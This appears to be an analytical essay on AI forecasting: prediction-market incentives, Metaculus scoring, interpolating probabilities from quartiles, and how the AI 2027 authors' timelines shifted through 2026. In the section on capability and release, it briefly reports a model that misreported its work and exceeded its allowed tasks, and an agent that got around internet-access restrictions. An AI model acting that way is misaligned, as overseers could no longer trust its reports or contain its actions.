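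The same applies in a milder form if the event makes everyone rich and money less important. Let v be the value of a unit of winnings if the milestone arrives, relative to its value if it does not. A trader who believes the probability is q will buy YES only below a price of

qv / (qv + 1 − q)

If q is 40% and winnings would be worth a quarter as much, that price is 14%. Traders who think this way would push the market price well below the probability they believe. The comment is weak evidence that many traders think this way, since it came from one person with 20 mana at stake and may have been a joke. Interest and loans would not help, because the payout would still be worth less when it arrives.

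Forecasting sites that don't use money have the same problem. On 26 October 2026, the community prediction on Metaculus was a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Nobody will be there to receive a score if the answer is Yes, so a forecaster who cares only about points should enter the lowest probability allowed, whatever they believe. The 1% may be sincere, but the scoring rule isn't evidence that it is.

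Metaculus averages each score from a question's opening to its scheduled closing date. If the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero, so accurate forecasts earn a smaller score. Without this rule, forecasters asked, for example, whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, because only a Yes can resolve the question early.

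This keeps forecasters honest, but it shrinks the rewards for good forecasts and the penalties for careless ones equally. If the RE-Bench question, which runs from June 2025 to the end of 2029, resolved on the median date forecast in August 2025, forecasters would keep about 40% of the average score they had earned until then. On the weakly general AI question, which closes in 2200, someone who had averaged 50 points since 2020 would finish with about 2 if it resolved in September 2027.

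One remedy, described in *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, is to count long-running questions toward medals that cover longer periods, so they don't compete with questions that close within weeks. For AI 2027, Metaculus used a question series. The leaderboard of a series offers neither prize money nor medals, so its forecasters must be motivated mostly by interest in the subject.

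**Stale forecasts.** A Metaculus forecast stands until the member who made it changes or withdraws it. On a question that runs for years, many members forget theirs or lose interest. In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, the author admits to being slow to revise forecasts on subjects they rarely follow.

Metaculus lets members "reaffirm" a forecast, which records the same value with a new date. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* states that this doesn't affect a member's own score but should make the community prediction more accurate. This is plausible, because a 30% forecast confirmed recently is better evidence than one made two years ago. But members gain nothing by reaffirming, and if only the most enthusiastic do it, their views will count for more than they should.

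Giving more weight to recent forecasts solves the problem only on questions that keep getting new ones. The e^√n formula weights forecasts by their order, not their age, so the newest gets the most weight even if it is two years old. Without new forecasts, the community prediction stays the same, even if the date it gives passes without the event happening. On the Gemini question, which closes in 2041, the estimate will stay at July 2029 until its one forecaster updates it or someone else submits a forecast.

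## What a date such as mid-2027 means in a forecast

When a forecast puts an AI milestone in "mid-2027", that may be the date in a story, the most likely year, a median, or the deadline of a yes-or-no question. These reflect very different expectations, even when they come from the same people.

| Kind of date | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario date | When the event happens in one particular story | March 2027 for the superhuman coder in AI 2027 |
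| Mode | The single most likely year or month | 2027 for AGI, according to the scenario's authors in April 2025 |
| Median | The date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened | 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, for AGI, in April 2025 |
| Deadline | The last date on which the event still counts as a Yes | January 2027 in Manifold's market on superhuman coding |

A deadline says nothing about when anyone expects the event. The forecast is the probability attached to it, which can be 1% or 99%.

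The mode can fall much earlier than the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A scenario built from the most likely outcome each month would never include the event, although it is more likely than not to happen within two years. The most likely month for its first occurrence is month 1, at 3%, because by any later month it may already have happened, while the median is month 23.

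Forecasts for AI milestones tend to have a long tail of late dates, because a milestone that hasn't arrived can't arrive before today but might take decades. This tail makes the median later without changing the mode, which is the most likely date.

### The year in the title "AI 2027"

Lifland explains that the scenario's date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because rewriting the story for a later year would have taken a lot of work.

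Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, so he gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Lifland gave it a smaller chance still. Reading the title as a deadline therefore misjudges the forecast, since both considered it more likely that 2027 would end without AGI.

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that other papers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode, 2027, with a different kind of figure. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years.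 Counting from 2027 adds a year, so the newspapers exaggerated the change, though they were right that his forecast had moved later.

Some of them used another figure, the date that the AI Futures Project's computer model gives when every input is set to its median. This can differ a lot from the median of the model's results. Suppose a milestone requires two consecutive steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36%, so the median total is six years.

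A model's median may differ from its author's. In April 2025, two versions of the team's timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for possible errors and omissions in the model.

### From a date to a probability

To find the probability that something happens by mid-2027, a reader needs more than the median. The quartiles are usually enough for an estimate. If F(d) is the probability that the event happens by date d, and a and b are the nearest dates on either side for which the forecast gives a probability, then

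F(d) = F(a) + [F(b) − F(a)] × (d − a) / (b − a)

On 11 August 2025, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 31 March 2027 for a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench and an upper quartile of 22 October 2027. The two dates are 205 days apart, and 30 June comes 91 days after the median. The probability by 30 June 2027 is therefore

50% + 25% × 91/205 ≈ 61%

This method, linear interpolation, assumes that forecasters spread their probability evenly between the two dates. They probably didn't, but the true figure has to be between 50% and 75%, so the error can't be very large. Interpolation is less reliable beyond the upper quartile. The same forecast had about 24% of its probability between October 2027 and the end of 2029, and most of that probably falls in the earlier part of the period.

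An event has less than a 50% chance of happening by a deadline that falls before the median forecast date. By late October 2025, the median on the RE-Bench question was 30 July 2027, so a score of 1.5 by 30 June 2027 had gone from likely to slightly unlikely.

Converting dates into probabilities also lets readers compare different kinds of question. In February 2025, Anthony's Metaculus question about weakly general AI had a median of October 2027 and a lower quartile of 25 December 2025, which means a probability of about 25% by the end of 2025. A month later, traders in Manifold's market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 gave it 29%. The two probabilities were close, even though the Manifold market also required the agreement of industry experts.

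### What passing time does

Forecasts drift as time passes without the milestone happening, even if there is no bad news about AI. The probability on a "before mid-2027" question falls because less time remains, and the predicted date on a "when" question moves later because the early dates have passed.

Manifold's market on whether AI will surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027 stood at 40% in early August 2025. Accrue's *Markets by Richard Branman* shows it at 8% in June 2026. If the chance of a Yes had been the same every month for the 18 months, the passage of time alone would have lowered the estimate from 40% to about 19% by then. Traders who expected the monthly chance to grow as AI improved should have lowered their estimates by less than that. The rest of the fall probably reflects a change of opinion, though a single bet can move such a small market by several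 points.

For a "when" question, the calculation starts by removing the dates that have passed. If the event has not happened by date t, the probability that it happens by a later date d is

[F(d) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had quartiles of 23 September 2026, 3 September 2027 and 1 November 2029. Interpolating between these dates gives a 45% probability of arrival by 30 June 2027, but that includes about 27 percentage points for dates that had already passed. Excluding those dates leaves 73 points, of which 18 fall by the end of June 2027, so the corrected probability is about 25%.

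| | As stated on 26 October 2026 | With earlier dates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 30 June 2027 | 45% | 25% |
| Probability by 31 December 2027 | 54% | 36% |
| Median | 3 September 2027 | about November 2028 |

The median moves by 14 months because the calculation removes more than a quarter of the probability, and the probability after 2027 is spread thinly. By 4 December, with the question apparently still open, the same calculation gives about 22% for mid-2027 and a median in late December 2028.

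A median can move later simply because time has passed without the milestone arriving, even if forecasters are no more sceptical. On 31 August 2025, the quartiles on Anthony's question were 9 January 2026, 19 April 2027 and 5 June 2030. If forecasters had learned nothing by 20 June 2026 except that the milestone had not arrived, their median should have moved to about May 2029. This estimate is rough because it is interpolated between quartiles about three years apart. The actual median on Metaculus was 23 June 2028, which was 14 months later than before but almost a year earlier than the estimate. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about AI, or many of them may never have removed past dates from their forecasts.

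### A lower quartile in the past

Whether to remove the past dates depends on why the forecast includes them. If they come from forecasts that members forgot to update, they are wrong, and 25% is the better estimate for mid-2027. But some members may believe that a system has already met the criteria and only needs confirmation, and removing their past dates would discard a real opinion.

Between June and October, the lower quartile moved seven weeks earlier, from 11 November 2026 to 23 September, so forgotten forecasts alone can't explain the September date. Some forecasters must have added probability to dates before late September, perhaps because GPT-6 Astra was released early that month. But they may have entered those forecasts in August or September and not looked at them since.

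If half of the probability on past dates reflects forecasters' current beliefs and the rest comes from outdated forecasts, the chance of an answer by 30 June 2027 is about 37%. Nobody outside Metaculus can determine the actual split from the quartiles, so any estimate from 25% to 45% is defensible.

This copy probably dates from 26 October, although one search listing labels it 26 July. The question had 682 comments in this copy, compared with 617 on 20 June, and an increase of 65 fits four months better than five weeks. The date matters because the lower quartile of 23 September needs explaining only if that day had already passed.

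Less popular questions can also have quartile dates that have already passed. In the same listing, the lower quartile for the launch of an American-style "Manhattan or Apollo project" for AGI was 10 July 2026, more than three months in the past. Only 91 people had answered that question, so forecasts that people forgot to update are a likelier explanation there.

### Questions about mid-2027

Several existing questions have a deadline or a median around the middle of 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is about models trained with at least 10^27 operations. In AI 2027, OpenBrain already has such a model in late 2025. When the RAND question opened in September 2025, the largest known model, Grok 4, had been trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, half the threshold. The forecasts come from RAND Forecasting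 Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

In *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, NMorrison (2023) asks about superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to pursue the goals their developers intend. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI will be among the best forecasters on its site.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
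|---|---|---|---|
| Will a US organization publish a model trained with 10^27 operations before 1 June 2027? | 81% | 17 December 2025 | not shown |
| Will a non-US organization do so? | 55% | 17 December 2025 | not shown |
| Will OpenAI announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment? | 1% | September 2025 | 215 |
| When will an AI score 1.5 on RE-Bench? | 30 July 2027 | 28 October 2025 | 50 |
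| When will an OpenAI model of GPT-4.1's size have an 8-hour, 80% time horizon? | 21 July 2027 | 5 August 2026 | 2 |
| When will the first weakly general AI arrive? | 3 September 2027 | 26 October 2026 | about 1,800 |
| When will an AI be among Metaculus's best forecasters? | 23 January 2028 | 18 November 2025 | 17 |

Each percentage in the table is the probability that a milestone happens by a deadline, and each date is when a milestone becomes as likely as not to have happened, so readers can't use the table to rank the milestones from soonest to latest. The forecasts were also made at different times. A probability given in December 2025 for a June 2027 deadline covered almost 18 months, of which less than six remain.

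The estimate for AI forecasters has a median in 2028 but still leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date. An undated Metaculus (2024) copy of the question, also with 17 forecasters, has a median of 11 February 2028 and a lower quartile of 27 August 2026. Interpolating between those dates gives a probability of about 39% by 30 June 2027.

These forecasts may be too cautious, because AI forecasting has improved since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes ordinary AI models in May 2026 as close to the Metaculus community prediction, though still far from the site's professional forecasters. Metaculus estimates that software built for forecasting improves results as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models would. The seventeen people who made these forecasts rarely return to a question, so they may not have taken any of this into account.

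### How the wording changes the answer

In surveys, AI researchers give very different timelines depending on whether the question is "by which year is there a 50% chance?" or "how likely is it by 2047?" Both questions are about the same set of beliefs, so a consistent person could answer either one by reading a point off the same probability curve.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes two versions of its questions about timing. In the fixed-probabilities version, researchers gave the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The wording affected the answers to every question about timing.

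The effect reappeared in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, found that the fixed-probabilities wording made timelines 57% shorter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at every task. Researchers who named years gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. The answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

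A deadline 20 years away falls between those two medians. One group would therefore put the chance of reaching the milestone by then above 50% and the other would put it below 50%, even though the groups differed mainly in the question they were asked. The surveys don't show which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so there is no basis for adjusting one group's answers to match the other's.

This makes forecasts hard to compare over time unless the wording stays the same. To see whether opinions had changed between 2016 and 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* looked at 49 people who had answered the same version both times. Their median moved from 2062 to 2076. If some of them had switched versions, the wording alone could have caused a shift at least that large.

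On forecasting platforms, a "when" question resembles the fixed-probabilities version, and a market with a deadline resembles the fixed-years version. The effect could make a Metaculus date look more optimistic than a Manifold price even if both groups had the same beliefs. It may be smaller on these platforms than in the surveys, because the surveys concerned events decades away and regular forecasters can check a date against the probability it implies. The two sites' close match on weak AGI in early 2025 is mildly reassuring, but it is only one case.

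### From capability to resolution

A forecaster can be right about what AI can do by mid-2027 and still give the wrong answer to a question about mid-2027. A company has to train the system and then release or describe it, and then others have to measure it and apply the resolution criteria. Each step can take weeks or months, and the dates in different questions refer to different steps. For example, the date for the superhuman coder refers to internal use, and the date for weakly general AI refers to public description.

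The RAND Forecasting Initiative question uses the model's publication date, so a model that finishes training in April 2027 but comes out in June doesn't count. If a developer publishes a model in May without revealing how much computing power it used, the initiative waits for an estimate from Epoch AI, which could arrive well after the deadline. It then resolves the question as of the publication date and doesn't score forecasts made after that date. If it turns out, possibly after months of forecasting, that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10^27 operations, the initiative annuls the question.

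GPT-6.1 Astra shows how long the gap between capability and release can become. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that it also improved in several ways, including at writing and handling complex jobs on its own. OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base model, but Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the company gave no new release date.

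Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra could have passed some threshold that GPT-6 Astra could not. A question about internal capability should then resolve Yes, if anyone outside OpenAI could find out. A question about released models would stay open. A question that accepts a developer's published results would depend on whether OpenAI published any. No public evidence shows that GPT-6.1 Astra passed a particular milestone, but outsiders have little way to rule that out.

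AI 2027's timelines supplement puts the lag between internal and public models at 1.2 months. That may still be a fair median, but a median doesn't show how long the longest delays are. If a question counts only released models, someone who expects a company to reach the capability internally in May 2027 should leave considerable probability for dates after June, and some for the company never releasing that model.

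A pause in training, unlike a shelved release, delays the capability itself. OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Some forecasts deliberately exclude such delays. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government action to slow it. One of its calculations puts the automated coder in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace. If companies or governments slow development, the automated coder could arrive later without contradicting the forecast, but a prediction market with a mid-2027 deadline would still resolve No.

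## How the estimates moved in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in April 2027. Ten months later their median was June 2028, and by late October 2026 it was September 2027. AI 2027 also pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them closer again in 2026. News about AI can cause such changes, but so can a new calculation method, a different definition of the milestone, or a different group of forecasters.

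### How a sound forecast moves

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, each weighted by how likely it is:

p(today) = E[p(later)]

If a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and an informative test result is due next month, their estimates after a good and a bad result should average 40%, weighted by how likely each result is. If they think the two results are equally likely and a good one would raise their estimate to 55%, a bad one has to lower it to 25%. If a bad result would lower it only to 35%, the average would be 45%, and their estimate should already be 45%.

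The rule allows long runs in one direction. The probability of meeting a deadline falls a little with each uneventful month, and the small chance of a jump to 100% balances those falls. A median date doesn't have to follow the rule. In Lifland's example of an event with a 3% chance each month, the median stays 23 months away for as long as nothing happens, so the date predictably slips by a month every month. A fair test for predictable movement therefore has to use the probability of arrival by a fixed date.

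Uncertainty should also shrink on average as evidence comes in. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project agrees but adds that its own uncertainty could easily grow, because longer timelines would spread the probability over more years.

The same reasoning limits how much a probability should move in total. The product p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the forecaster follows the rule, then for each revision

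E[(change in p)²] = p(1 − p) now − E[p(1 − p)] afterwards

Over many revisions, the squared changes should therefore add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. If a forecast swings between 30% and 70% ten times, its squared changes total 1.6. That is more than six times the highest average total that reasonable updating could produce on any question, so the forecasters are almost certainly overreacting. Smaller excesses can happen by luck, so they are weak evidence of overreaction unless they recur across many unrelated questions.

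### The two Metaculus medians

The table gives the medians for both general AI questions, taken from dated copies. The percentages are interpolated between each forecast's quartiles and include any probability that forecasters still assigned to dates that had already passed.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI, median | Weakly general AI, chance by end of 2027 | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
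| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 51% | 31 July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 56% | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 56% | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | – | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 43% | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | – | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 54% | 8 November 2030 |

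The medians for weakly general AI span 16 months, but the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 stays between 43% and 56%. Forecasters spread their probability thinly around the median, so a modest change of opinion moves the median a lot. In the June 2026 copy of the Metaculus forecasts, each month between the lower quartile and the median had about 1.3 percentage points of probability.

Between June and October 2026, the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved less than 10 months earlier. The changes in probability were similar. The chance of general AI by the end of 2030 rose from about 36% to 51%, and the chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2027 rose from 43% to 54%. The medians moved by different amounts mostly because the forecast for general AI, the stricter question, is spread over many more years, so the same change in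 probability moves its median further.

The squared changes in the weakly general AI column add up to about 0.03, while uncertainty barely fell, since 51% and 54% are both close to even odds. After 20 months of news, forecasters were about as unsure as they had been at the start whether the criteria would be met by the end of 2027. That is more movement than the rule predicts for such a small drop in uncertainty, but only about an eighth of what it predicts for a question that starts at 50% and is followed until it resolves. Five readings of one question are too few to show that the crowd overreacts.

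The estimates moved to later dates in 2025 and early 2026, and the passage of time accounts for much of this change. Members' explanations are little help with the rest. In October 2025, the "key factors" on Anthony's question included an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes, while reliable chains of more than 50 agent steps had only one vote despite being a serious indicator of progress.

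Most of the shift to the earlier dates of autumn 2026 happened between late July and late October. Metaculus gives no reasons for it. Judging by the timing, the obvious candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September with striking benchmark results and talk of AGI. This explanation fits the weaker question better than the stricter one, because a new language model has little direct bearing on whether a robot can assemble a model car. The median for general AI still moved almost two years earlier in three months. Some forecasters may have been responding to the general impression that AGI was close, or they may expect better models to speed up robotics too.

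Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few dozen people who came to the page after Astra's release could instead have produced most of the change. In that case, most of the 1,900 forecasters may not have changed their minds. The general AI question gained only 16 comments between June and October, which suggests that discussion did not increase much.

Several well-known forecasters changed their minds because of METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The last row predates the study, so the autumn movement on Metaculus can't be a reaction to it.

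A steady estimate isn't a sign of quality either. Manifold's copy of the stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, apparently has 23 traders. In mid-December 2025, its expected date was January 2036. By 18 April 2026, four months later, the date had slipped four months to May 2036. It probably moved so little because hardly anyone was trading. The gap with Metaculus doesn't necessarily mean the two groups disagreed, because Manifold's expected date is an average, and a long tail of late dates pulls an average well beyond the median.

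### Two markets with deadlines

Manifold's market on the best time horizon by August 2026 split its answers into ranges of hours. The combined probability of 16 hours or more was 30% in September 2025, 22% in October, 15% in December and 21% on 7 February 2026.

A trader who saw a downward trend in the share by December and bet on a further fall would have lost money by February, as bets on a visible trend should in a market that works well. The squared changes add up to about 0.015, less than the 0.044 fall in uncertainty, so these four prices show no sign of overreaction.

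No trader explained the February rise in a comment, but METR had switched to its new set of tasks nine days before that copy was made, and the switch brought every range closer. Traders may have been reacting to the new measurements as much as to better models.

The market on whether AI will surpass all living humans at coding by January 2027 fell much further, from about 45% in spring 2025 to 40% in August and 8% in June 2026. The drop from 45% to 40% is not meaningful, because a single tiny bet had produced the 45%. The passage of time alone explains about two thirds of the drop from 40% to 8%.

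The rest of the fall came after the AI 2027 team had moved its own dates earlier, but the two changes are compatible. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had only come forward to mid-2028, so a forecaster could have become more optimistic about 2028 while giving up on the market's deadline of January 2027. The market also requires AI to replace every living developer in all of their technical work, which is arguably harder than being worth more to a company than its engineers.

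### The AI 2027 authors up to January 2026

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI from old posts, surveys and forecasts. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had both moved their dates steadily earlier before AI 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2035 by mid-2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 when the scenario was published. Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, though the earliest figures are guesses based on probabilities he had entered on Metaculus.

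Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, which suggests that he was adjusting too slowly, particularly since a median should move later when time passes uneventfully. In 2021 he deliberately allowed for the possibility that people who work on AI safety are biased toward short timelines. In 2022 he concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two academic benchmarks. The five revisions are weaker evidence of slow adjustment than five independent mistakes would be, because surprise at the rapid improvement of language models probably caused several of them.

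The direction reversed in 2025, and the table covers the changes from then on. The last column sorts the reasons for each change by kind. The authors don't do this themselves, so the sorting is a judgement.

| Period | Change | Main stated reasons | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI: 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work | Model |
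| July 2025 | Lifland, AGI: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" | Model and evidence |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo, AGI: 2028 to December 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario | Mostly evidence |
| November 2025 | Lifland, AGI: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Model |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation: about 1.5 years earlier for both | Faster growth in time horizons, and an easier threshold | Evidence, measurement and judgement |
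| August 2026 | All dates: slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue | Model and definition |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: now likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic | Evidence |

"Downlift" presumably refers to evidence from mid-2025 that AI tools were slowing some experienced programmers down.

The new model that Lifland mentions came out in December 2025 as the AI Futures Model. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than that of the model published with the scenario in April 2025, and the team attributed most of the difference to better modelling. The later date is therefore weak evidence of a sharp slowdown in AI progress, since the April model would also have given a later date if the team had built it with the same care.

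The forecasters adjust their model's estimates. In January 2026, Lifland's estimate for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his estimate for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's gap between the two milestones was too long because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the rate the scenario predicted. At that pace, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. These dates were later than the scenario's but earlier than Kokotajlo's median for AGI, December 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the real dates to be later because of slower growth in computing power and staff.

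### The move earlier in April 2026

In April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two changes to the model's inputs as the main reasons:

- Both authors now thought METR's time horizon was doubling faster. Their earlier estimate was 5.5 months, and the new ones were 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
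- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By a rough calculation, the faster doubling accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in time, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If a working year has 2,000 hours, getting from there to three years takes 12.3 doublings, or about 68 months at the old rate. At four months per doubling it takes 49 months, and lowering the requirement to one year reduces that to 43. The project's dates are earlier than these because its model allows doublings to speed up.

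The faster doubling only partly reflects new information about AI, since some of it comes from METR's new set of tasks, which gave a steeper trend than the old one. Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast twice, because it raised the measured trend and led Kokotajlo to lower the threshold. Counting it twice is legitimate if working with the model taught him something the measurement missed, but the two changes are not independent evidence.

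The update also mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. A few respected researchers at AI companies still predicted automated AI research sooner than the authors did, and the authors gave this a little weight.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year. Within weeks, she judged her expectations for AI programming too low, after METR measured a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Revising a full-year forecast so early suggests that her range was too narrow, although the measurement that prompted the revision was unusually noisy and METR soon lowered it.

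### Uplift and revenue in August 2026

By August the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons as a basis for forecasting dates, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other methods. One uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The other, which it prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

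An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is the present uplift, U the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings over 21 months, or about May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

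The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI sped up developers by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound, the formula gives a date of about spring 2030 for the automated coder. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that Kokotajlo derived from the company's surveys, the formula gives a wait of nine months, until early 2027.

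The surveys are weak evidence for the doubling time too. The first, in September 2025, found a median uplift of 1.25 among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. The later figure of 4 is a geometric mean, and the increase may partly reflect the change in averaging method and different respondents. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was a compromise with researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

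The revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo saw this as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They concede they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own inputs. Brendan Halstead, a co-author publishing his forecasts for the first time, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

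This update also introduced the rule that the forecasts ignore deliberate slowdowns. Some of the authors had already been ignoring them, although the project's documentation implied that the forecasts took them into account. Anyone who had allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even without new evidence about AI. The authors describe the overall change as small.

### The METR study and the November update

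The largest revision came three months later. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main results. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025, and have gained about 29 points a year since then. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

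METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, on these figures AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopted that factor of 1.7 on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and concluded that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule. This conclusion is compatible with the scenario's multiplier of 3 in January 2027, because that multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, while the factor of 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. To speed up overall progress by 1.7, AI has to speed up the algorithmic part by considerably more.

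The authors now focus on the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an edition of his AI newsletter, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

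The authors tried several calculations:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
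| Exponential growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

These methods share much of their data, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it seems. The February date moved later when the runs had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

Before the study, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. When an observation is that surprising, either the model or the observation is wrong. Keeping only the runs that match it assumes that METR's estimate is correct. METR would not have been surprised if the true increase were a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their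 model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

### Was the November change predictable?

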